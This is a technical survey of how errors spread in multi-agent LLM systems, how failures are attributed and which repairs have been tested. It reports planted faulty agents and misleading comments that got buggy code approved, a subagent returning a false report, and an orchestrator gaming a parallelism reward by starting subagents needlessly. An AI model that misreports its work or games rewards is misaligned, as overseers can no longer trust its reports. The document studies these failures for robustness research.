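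### What happens to an error planted on purpose

Researchers can study how errors spread by putting one into a working system and comparing the results with and without it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced errors in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote one agent's instructions so that the agent would keep doing its job but make errors that were hard to notice. In the second, the agent was unchanged, but a model altered its messages before they reached the other agents, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message.

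The study tested six systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with one faulty agent at a time. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Systems tested | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Flat | All talk to each other as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
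| Hierarchical | Some talk to each other, with another agent above them | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, without explaining the difference. The three arrangements ranked in the same order for both models and both methods.

This is limited evidence for orchestrators, because the hierarchical systems didn't divide the work the way an orchestrator does. In MAD, for example, two agents debate the same question and a judge decides between them. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the top agent seeing several versions of the same answer. An orchestrator that gives each part to only one subagent has no second version to compare, so in that respect it is more like the linear systems. The comparison also rests on few systems. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, so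 on the other three tasks the linear and flat arrangements had one system each.

Errors did somewhat more damage when they came from the agent giving instructions. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the programming problems when its product manager, which sets the work, was faulty, and 26.8% when its engineer was. Camel solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. These gaps are seven or eight of the 164 problems, so they are only weak evidence that faulty instructions do more harm than faulty execution.

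Most systems coped better with syntax errors than with valid code that did the wrong thing. Some systems even did better with planted errors. In one case, a program for Fibonacci numbers already had a wrong value. The planted error was more obvious, so another agent asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both errors.

A reassuring comment could instead lead a reviewer to miss a bug. One function was supposed to report whether a bank balance ever fell below zero, but it returned the wrong answer. A reviewing agent found the bug when the code had no comments, but approved the code when the faulty line had a comment stating that the bug had been fixed. Comments like this misled all six systems. This helps explain how an orchestrator can accept a false return report, like the one from the fines subagent, even when it has the code available.

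*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks a planted error by measuring the share of agents that have adopted it at each step. In workflows where agents act in sequence, the share rises one agent at a time. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent is more likely to adopt the error with each additional neighbour that repeats it. If one neighbour would convince an agent 30% of the time, three would do so about 66% of the time. An orchestrator can spread an error faster than a chain does because it can put the same false statement into every brief at once.

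These experiments show what happens after an error, but not how often agents make one. The error rate depends on the model and the task, and the models Huang and colleagues tested are long out of date.

### Five architectures on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing agents, using the same prompts and tools for each and planting no errors. The five were a single agent; three agents that worked without contact and had their answers combined at the end; three agents that debated; an orchestrator with three subagents; and a hybrid in which the subagents could also message each other. The study tested each architecture on four benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later tests on 20 tasks from each of two more benchmarks brought the total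 to 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark.

This table gives the approximate percentage of tasks solved on the first four benchmarks, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | One agent | No contact | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a financial analyst) | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| WorkBench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
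| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |
| Average | 47 | 37 | 48 | 46 |

On average, the orchestrator made almost no difference, because a large gain in finance cancelled out a large loss in PlanCraft. A financial question can have separate parts, such as revenue and costs, but each move in PlanCraft changes the materials available for the next. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the blocks and made the object in three turns. An orchestrator assigned one subagent to research the recipe, which takes one step to look up, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third subagent did necessary work.

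Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The results on all four benchmarks fit this, but the dependent steps in PlanCraft's tasks could explain the PlanCraft result just as well. The term that directly tests the threshold in their statistical model isn't significant after they correct for testing many terms.

The architectures in the comparison may not have used the same amount of computing. Kim and colleagues report equal token budgets, but on their measure a single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the orchestrator achieved 21.5, with almost the same success rate. This implies that the orchestrator used about three times as many tokens, in which case its average result is less favorable than it looks.

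### What "17.2 times" measures

People often quote two other numbers from this study: an error amplification of 17.2 for agents that have no contact with each other and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. *Biological Motifs* cites both beside its own formula, which defines amplification as the system's chance of failure divided by a single agent's.

The two numbers can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed on 53% of the tasks in the table, so even a system that failed every time would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The actual ratios were 1.18 for agents with no contact and 1.01 for the orchestrator. *Biological Motifs* also proves that its ratio can't exceed the number of agents, which was three for the agents with no contact.

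An early version of the study defined amplification as a ratio of error rates, which probably caused the confusion. In the revised version, 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" figures. They come from an analysis of the tokens in the recorded runs and estimate how much coordination failures compound as agents interact, with a single agent set at 1.0. They don't measure how often runs fail, and a run can contain many errors and still end with the right answer.

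Even in that sense, the numbers are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues found the highest amplification among agents that had no contact with each other, even though these agents had no coordination failures because they never coordinate. They also had only one figure per architecture, which they applied to every benchmark. In their statistical model, this figure had no significant effect on success by itself.

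Their direct measurements of factual errors show a much smaller effect. Agents with no contact made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, while systems with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer on average. This supports the idea that an orchestrator can stop some errors from reaching the answer. Agents also failed to use facts established earlier in the task less often with an orchestrator (8.3%) than a single agent did (16% to 25%). Losing information in hand-offs would be expected to raise this rate, so in these short tasks the orchestrator seems to have made up for whatever the briefs left out when it combined the results. Letting the subagents message each other as well raised coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

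Results are less consistent with newer models. With GPT-5.2, three agents that did not communicate did 22% worse on BrowseComp-Plus than a single agent, but with two Gemini 3 models they did 11% and 6% better.

### Finding the step that ruined a run

With a planted error, the researchers know where the trouble started. In an ordinary failed run, somebody has to work back from the wrong result, and the agent that reports the problem may not have caused it. In an invented example, a user asks for a newspaper report of the flood that damaged the town library in 1998:

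1. The orchestrator asks a search agent to find articles about the flood.
2. The search agent looks for "library flood" in headlines only, and passes on three articles.
3. A reading agent reads all three and correctly reports that none of them mentions the damage.
4. The orchestrator tells the user that no such report exists.

The archive does contain the report, under the headline "River ruins 4,000 books".

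The reading agent is the first to report finding nothing, but it did its job properly, and reading those three articles more carefully would not have helped. If the search agent had searched the full text, the reading agent would have received the right article. The search in step 2 is therefore the decisive error, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

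Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write this as a formula. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. Then:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0, and otherwise 0

The decisive error is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ is 1. The definition uses the earliest step because several pairs may qualify. In the example, the orchestrator could also have saved the run at step 4 by asking for a broader search.

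The definition of a decisive error keeps the steps before the correction unchanged but adjusts the steps after it "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even a harmless one, because all the later steps are corrected too. An annotator therefore has to judge which later steps would really have changed, usually without running anything.

### Who&When and three ways of searching a log

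Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. One system was Magentic-One, and a program called CaptainAgent generated the others by assembling a team for each question. The questions came from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another set of tasks that need web research. Three experts spent 84 hours in total annotating the failures. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, which they settled by discussion.

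The researchers then asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, using three methods:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and gives an answer.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

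The table averages the accuracy over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

On the generated systems' logs, the best method for finding the faulty step was barely better than guessing, which does fairly well because those logs have at most ten steps. Magentic-One's logs have up to 130 steps, and on those a random guess found the right step 4.2% of the time and no single method exceeded 8.8%. Reading the whole log at once helps to identify the agent at fault, since that can depend on what the other agents did, but the model then has trouble picking out one step in a long text. Choosing the agent first and then going through only its steps raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One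 logs to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

Accuracy by agent is also a lenient measure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because the same agent acts many times. A developer told only that the search agent was responsible may still have to read dozens of its steps.

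Near misses would be useful to a developer, and on the Magentic-One logs the all-at-once method came within five steps of the annotated step in 43% of cases. But *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which tested several methods with a small Qwen model, found that many predictions on those logs missed by more than 30 steps.

Later methods rely less on a language model's judgment. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, and a separate trained model then looks for the step that stands out from its neighbours. It reports clearly better accuracy on Who&When than methods that ask a language model to judge, with much less computation.

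### What fuller traces add

Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything in its context at the time. In the flood example, the search agent's standing instructions might have limited it to searching headlines. Its output would look the same, but the fault would belong to whoever wrote the instructions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone.

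The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs, with the full prompts, the messages each agent received, the tool results and the system's design. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single coding agent, so the annotators treated its planning, coordinating and tool-using parts as separate components. Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

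| What the attributing agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full trace, and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In these tests, an agent with access to the correct answer to the task searched the trace and looked up details as needed. Without that answer, it found the right step from the full trace in 26.1% of cases.

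The missing inputs matter even more for hand-off failures than these numbers suggest, because without a record of what the receiver got, nobody can confirm that information was lost in the hand-off.

Rerunning should in principle be the best test, since it replaces the annotator's guess about what would have happened with an actual run. So far it has added little, since the increase from 30.3% to 33.3% comes from six more correct answers among the 220 failures. A successful rerun can also mislead, because agents' results vary. If a system would solve the task in two out of five attempts anyway, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. A convincing test would repeat the run several times both with and without the correction.

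### When experts blame different steps

Even a perfect trace may not settle which step was at fault. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have more than one reasonable explanation. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another may find it acceptable to start with code, so the two will locate the first mistake at different steps.

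Three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts chose them, and compare this ranking with one made by asking a model several times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's runs and 0.79 on CaptainAgent's, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. They conclude that the poor results on Who&When come from its assumption of a single right answer, not from the models.

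The experts' disagreement about which steps were harmful doesn't show that they would disagree about the earliest decisive one. They were marking every harmful step, and people can agree about the main cause of a failure while disagreeing about lesser ones. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may be ones the other two missed. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose a single step, agreed fairly well before any discussion. Still, a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some sensible answers wrong, so the 14.2% on Who&When probably understates how useful the models' suggestions are.

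Different rules for assigning blame can also point to different steps even when everyone agrees on the facts. Chen and colleagues define the failing step as the point where failure becomes inevitable. If an agent makes something up and a later agent has the job of checking it, the run can still be saved, so they blame the checker that misses the mistake. In the flood example, the search agent is at fault at step 2 under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but the orchestrator is at fault at step 4 under Chen and colleagues' rule if it is responsible for questioning empty results.

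### Counting failures with an unreliable judge

Weak attribution distorts counts in a predictable direction. If s is the true share of failures with a given cause, r is the share of those that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of other failures that it wrongly gives the same label, then:

reported share = s × r + (1 − s) × f

Suppose orchestrators cause 20 of 100 failures and subagents cause 80, and a judge identifies the cause correctly in two-thirds of each group. It correctly attributes about 13 failures to the orchestrator and wrongly attributes about 27 more, so the orchestrator's reported share is 40%, twice the true one. The distortion is greatest for rare causes. If hand-off losses make up 3% of failures, and a judge finds 77% of them but wrongly applies the label to 5% of other failures, it reports about 7%, and most of those cases aren't hand-off losses. Researchers can correct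 for this if they know how often the judge finds real cases and how often it applies the label wrongly, but people must label many runs to get a reliable estimate for a rare failure.

Counts of errors per agent can show large differences even when many individual attributions are wrong. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors, though they were often wrong about individual logs. A developer can probably use such counts to decide which agent to fix first. They are much less useful for detecting a small change, such as a fall in hand-off losses from 4% to 3% after the briefs are changed.

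An orchestrator's faults are especially hard to separate from a subagent's. Chen and colleagues' annotators blamed the orchestrator or planner for 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, and blamed most of the rest on agents that do work such as browsing the web or editing code. In Magentic-One, the decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps, where the orchestrator plans and assigns the work. Automatic attribution is least accurate for early errors, with an accuracy of 8% in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible problem until a subagent fails to carry it out, so automatic attribution could easily attribute orchestrators' errors to subagents.

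This count also depends on the rule used to assign blame. Li and colleagues' runs included 42 cases in which a subagent failed and no other agent took over its work. Depending on the rule, these could be attributed to the subagent for failing or to the orchestrator for not responding.

Some integration failures have no single culprit under any rule. In the library program, storing dates as either text or numbers is fine. Changing either choice to match the other would fix the crash, so both meet the test for a decisive error, and under the earliest-step rule the blame falls on whichever subagent happened to write its code first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the blame would probably fall on the orchestrator for not running the two parts together, which is a fault somebody could correct.

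The definitions also assume that only one agent acts at each step. That suits Magentic-One but not a harness that runs 20 subagents at once. There, the step that counts as "earliest" may depend only on which subagent was faster. AppSci-Bench avoided most of these problems by choosing one field name in advance and checking which agents had it. This method works only for facts that researchers know to look for.

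## Which repairs have been tested

Researchers can test a repair without knowing which agent caused the failure, by changing the system, running the same tasks again and comparing the results. Cemri and colleagues used this method to test two changes to ChatDev, the simulated software company in their dataset, keeping GPT-4o as the model.

The first change clarified the roles. ChatDev's product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered everything the user wanted. Under the new prompts, only the more senior agent could end a conversation, and reviewing agents had to look for edge cases specific to the task. The second change altered the workflow. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once. In the new version, the program went back for more work, up to a maximum number of rounds, until the technology officer confirmed that it satisfied all the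 reviews. The paper's main text describes this second change as a check against the task's overall objective.

The original system got 25.0% of 32 small programs right. The version with clearer roles got 34.4%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points, or three programs. The version with the new workflow got 40.6%, a gain of 15.6 points, or five programs. Even if no program got worse, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the version with clearer roles got about one more answer right than the original, and the version with the new workflow about three more.

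Both repairs target agents that overstep their roles, runs that end too early, and weak checking. Neither supplies facts missing from a hand-off or makes two parts agree on a format. The better version still failed on 19 of the 32 programs, and Cemri and colleagues don't consider the improvements substantial.

Similar changes were also tested on AG2, using 200 mathematics exercises and six repetitions. A clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy by 4.6 points with GPT-4o but had no significant effect with GPT-4.

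### Separate copies and tested merges

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tests CAID, a system meant to stop agents from overwriting each other's files or building on unfinished work. CAID applies the methods human programmers use to share a codebase.

The orchestrator first draws a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one piece of work to another means that the second needs the first. If C is the set of pieces already finished and merged, the rule for starting a piece v is:

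v is ready if every piece with an arrow to v is in C

In the library program, the fines part depends on the stored loans, so its subagent would start only after the loans code was in the main copy. That subagent could then read the date format instead of guessing it, but the two parts could no longer be written in parallel.

Each subagent works in a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project. Its brief is a structured file that names the files and functions to write and describes what they depend on. Files that depend heavily on each other go to the same subagent. When a subagent finishes, it runs the relevant tests and submits its changes, and the orchestrator merges them into the main copy. If they conflict with another subagent's changes, the subagent that submitted them has to fix the conflict. The orchestrator then updates the graph and assigns more work.

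Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent in the same harness on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write 16 Python libraries from supplied outlines and tests. In PaperBench, they reproduce the work in research papers, and a language model graded their code. CAID used four subagents on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | CAID | Cost of CAID | Time taken by CAID |
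|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench | GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Commit0-Lite | GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |

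All the gains except GLM 4.7's on Commit0-Lite were statistically significant. CAID never saved time, partly because the merges and tests happen one after another.

Some of CAID's gain over the single agent could come from extra computing. The single agent was limited to 100 steps, while CAID with Sonnet 4.5 averaged 313 on Commit0-Lite. Geng and Neubig doubled the single agent's limit to 200, but this helped little and sometimes lowered the score, so a simple lack of steps is an unlikely explanation. They didn't try giving the single agent a fresh context partway through, which later helped in the long runs by Lyu and colleagues.

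The best evidence for isolation comes from a version in which the subagents shared one folder and were told to stay out of each other's files. With Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, it scored 56.1, about halfway between the single agent and CAID. On PaperBench it scored 55.5, slightly below the single agent's 57.2 and well below CAID's 63.3. Instructions seem to work better when the project already has a clear file structure, as in Commit0-Lite, than when the orchestrator has to invent one.

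Separate copies don't help if the orchestrator divides the work badly. In one attempt at the minitorch library, it never assigned a file that many of the tests depended on, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. Another attempt, in which it did assign that file, passed 34.3%, and the single agent passed 17.4%. On the simpy library, four subagents with separate files passed 92.1%, but eight subagents passed only 44.3% after the orchestrator gave several of them functions in the same file. These are individual runs, so the exact differences mean little, but subtasks can clearly still be dropped or overlap even with separate copies.

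In tests on eight of the Commit0 libraries, Geng and Neubig also varied who checked the work. When the orchestrator reviewed every round, the pass rate was 60.2% and a run took about 61 minutes. When the subagents checked their own work, the pass rate was 55.1% and a run took 37 minutes.

Commit0 is a favorable setting for this repair because the agents receive the tests. In most projects somebody has to write the tests, and the tests can miss a serious fault, as in the Solidity run.

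### Hand-offs that software can check

A typed hand-off has named fields with fixed meanings, so the harness can check it or act on it. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced free-form messages between subagents with two kinds of typed record.

A knowledge record contains a finding, the part of the code it applies to and, optionally, a small test of whether the finding is true. If one subagent discovers that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, the harness shows that finding to any other subagent that opens the function, so no subagent has to remember it from an earlier message.

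A contract record describes an interface, including its function names, inputs and outputs. The harness turns it into placeholder code that other subagents can use immediately. When the real code arrives, the harness checks it against the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If a subagent changes a contract, the subagents that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version. Contracts are meant to prevent mismatched interfaces, and they could have caught the mismatched date formats in the library program if they had specified a format.

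Xue and colleagues compared teams that differed only in how they coordinated, keeping the model, plan, division of work and number of subagents the same. The tasks came from three benchmarks that involve building Python projects from written descriptions, and the models included Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The typed records raised the average test pass rate by 28.2% over free-form messages and cut the running time by 16.5%. The gain was 10.6% over a single agent and 8.5% over a team modelled on CAID.

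If these are relative gains, as the wording suggests, the team with free-form messages passed about 14% fewer tests than a single agent. More than half of the 28.2% gain therefore makes up for the harm caused by splitting the work. The CAID-style team did only about 2% better than a single agent. The improvement was much larger in most of Geng and Neubig's own experiments, although they used different models and tasks.

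The scale of that harm is consistent with their measurements of token use. A language model labelled the free-form teams' runs on one benchmark and attributed 26.8% of the tokens to repeated exploration and 22.2% to rework caused by incompatible decisions. Li and colleagues found very few missing contracts in commercial agents, but they counted incidents, not the work spent repairing them.

The contract check analyzes the code without running it, so it can't detect clashes in behavior, such as the outdated prices in STALE. A subagent that has to read a revised contract may also fail to adapt its code to match.

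Fixed fields are not enough if their contents are wrong. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied hand-offs containing private information, such as a medical appointment that only the scheduling agent should know about. Summaries of at most 25 words kept nearly all the practical facts, but often weakened or dropped the limits on how those facts could be used. On a scale where 1 means every limit survived word for word, the score was about 0.80 for uncompressed hand-offs and 0.57 for the short summaries.

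Adding a field that listed who could see each fact reduced leaks to 0 of 48 cases with both main models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the researchers deliberately put the wrong audience in the field, the private facts leaked in 44 of 48 cases, as often as with no limit. The correct version came from the researchers' answer key, so the result shows what a perfect field can do, not how often an orchestrator would fill it in correctly. Explicit prohibitions in plain language also helped, keeping leaks below 15%, while vague phrases such as "use discretion" led to leaks in 38% to 73% of cases, depending on the model.

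Other comparisons give less support to structured hand-offs. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a summary that kept the hand-off's fields still made a restriction inactive in 27.8% of 72 episodes, though no agent then took the forbidden action. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compared ways of passing an interrupted coding task to a new agent. Free-form summaries did about as well as structured notes in several conditions.

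The best format also depends on the receiver. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied models that took over half-finished bug fixes from each other. Removing the earlier agent's record helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, but hurt in the reverse case. A strong model probably gains little from a weaker one's mistakes, while a weak model can benefit from seeing good work.

### Letting subagents question the brief

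All these repairs are meant to get the hand-off right in advance. The system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* instead lets a subagent pause and ask for a different goal, more context, another tool or more time. The orchestrator revises the brief, and the subagent continues without losing its work. This targets lost context and tasks that change after the orchestrator has written the brief.

The fairest comparison uses Gemini 3 Flash for every role, because in the study's other tests the orchestrator and the single agent ran on different models. GAIA2, the second benchmark, includes tasks that change while the agent is working, for example when somebody replies to an email.

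| Benchmark | Best single agent | Best other multi-agent system | Subagents can ask for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 75.2% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| GAIA2 | 46.9% | 43.8% | 53.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 76% | 77% |

The gain is large only on GAIA2, where a brief is most likely to go out of date. In a more direct test, the researchers removed a tool while a subagent was working. The system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Fixed-interval checks by the orchestrator were less effective overall, because frequent checks interrupted the work and infrequent ones came too late.

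A subagent can ask only about a problem it can detect. The fines subagent in the library program had a clear brief and no sign that some readers were exempt, so it would have had no reason to ask.

### Training the orchestrator

Most of these systems rely on prompts and software, but Moonshot AI trained a model to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes the method, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The model tries many ways of doing a task, and training favors those that earn a higher reward. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, the trained model can direct up to 100 subagents without predefined roles.

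Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their reports like any other tool result. This avoids part of the attribution problem. If the orchestrator and the subagents were changing at once, training could easily reward a bad brief because a subagent did well despite it, or penalize a good brief because a subagent carried it out poorly.

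The reward for each attempt has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures whether the final result is good.
- r_parallel rewards starting subagents. Without it, the orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse.
- r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. It discourages spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator starts many subagents just to collect r_parallel.
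- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that shrink to zero during training, so that in the end only the result counts.

The orchestrator also has a limit on critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel:

critical steps = Σ (S_main + max S_sub), summed over the stages of the run

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in a stage, usually one, and max S_sub is the number the slowest subagent takes in that stage. If a 60-step job is split evenly among three subagents, it takes 21 critical steps, including the orchestrator's own. If it is split 50, 5 and 5, it takes 51. A tight limit on critical steps therefore gives the orchestrator an incentive to split the work evenly among subagents.

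The limit does little to prevent duplicated work. Adding four subagents that repeat one of the 20-step jobs would more than double the number of tokens but leave the total at 21. Only r_perf remains at the end of training, and it doesn't penalize waste that doesn't affect the answer.

Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4% on BrowseComp with subagents and 60.6% as a single agent. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the 17.8-point gain was available without subagents. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate facts, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and let the model reach a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The largest gain after BrowseComp's, from 41.6% to 58.3%, came on a benchmark that Moonshot, the model's developer, designed to reward parallel work.

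None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, because none includes an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents. The report shows that accuracy and parallelism rose together during training, but this wasn't a test on new tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way, and concluded that the published details were insufficient to reproduce the work.

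*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* includes the missing comparison, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The paper's training method uses the subagents' requests for changes. If a request shows that the original brief was at fault, the model writes a correction, and training moves the orchestrator towards the decision it would have made if it had seen that correction. If a request arose because the user changed the task, it isn't treated as a fault in the brief.

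| Orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Trained on expert examples | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Examples, then reward for the final result | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Examples, then reward and corrections | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Training improved delegation a great deal, but most of the gain on GAIA2 came from copying good examples. The corrections added 1.8 and 3.1 points to the scores reached with the final reward. *DynaFlow* (2026) and *E³-Orch* (2026) also train only the orchestrator. The reward in *E³-Orch* includes the cost of the run, which would discourage duplicated work that is not counted in critical steps.

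### Better design or better models?

One explanation for all these failures is that they are design faults that better briefs, isolation and checks can remove. The strongest support comes from tests that kept the model the same. With the model and plan unchanged, a team that had done worse than a single agent did better than one when it used Xue and colleagues' typed records. Using separate working copies instead of a shared folder raised Sonnet 4.5's PaperBench score by 7.8 points. In the experiments on mismatched parts, a full description or a short, accurate message recovered most of the loss.

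The other explanation is that the failures diminish as models improve. In AppSci-Bench, the strongest models never lost the field name, while weaker models in the same harness did. Better models may also choose better ways to delegate. When Lyu and colleagues allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to use subagents on the delta task, it sent them to investigate the original program and wrote all the code itself. This is close to Cognition's one-writer rule, although the harness didn't require it. When the researchers asked for parallel work, the orchestrator had subagents write separate modules and then combined them. Each approach was run only once.

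Current products still have some of these problems, however, as Li and colleagues found in commercial agents running on 2026 models.

Liu's results with chains of agents suggest how both explanations can be partly right. Every model lost information at the hand-off, but only in games too hard for it to learn in one attempt. A stronger model therefore loses information only on harder tasks than a weaker model does. If people give better models harder work, the failures could remain about as common in practice while disappearing from any fixed benchmark. In the games where models lost information, a longer hand-off note helped, but rewording the request for the note did not.

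The two explanations also overlap when the orchestrator writes the briefs and divides the work, because a better model then produces a better design. But even a very good subagent can't know about a choice that another subagent is making at the same time, and it can't stop another program from deleting its files. Those problems need a decision in advance or a change to the harness. Forgotten facts and vague briefs are more likely to become rarer as models improve, without either.

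The MAST appendix varies the model and the multi-agent system separately. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system-design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o in both systems, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system-design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

A better experiment would run an older and a newer model in both a plain harness and a repaired one, with contracts, separate copies and tests of the merged result. The tasks, tools, time limit and total number of tokens would stay the same. Each model would also do every task as a single agent, several times, which gives the loss from splitting:

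L = single-agent score − multi-agent score

Suppose the older model loses 15 points in the plain harness and 3 in the repaired one. If the newer model loses 14 and 3, the harness design matters and the newer model has barely helped. If it loses 3 in both, the newer model has made the repairs unnecessary. Swapping only the orchestrator's model, and then only the subagents', would show whether an improvement came from better briefs or better work on the subtasks.

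The tasks would have to be difficult for both models. If the newer model could solve nearly all of them, whether alone or with subagents, L would be close to zero, and the experiment would miss any failures that remain on harder work.
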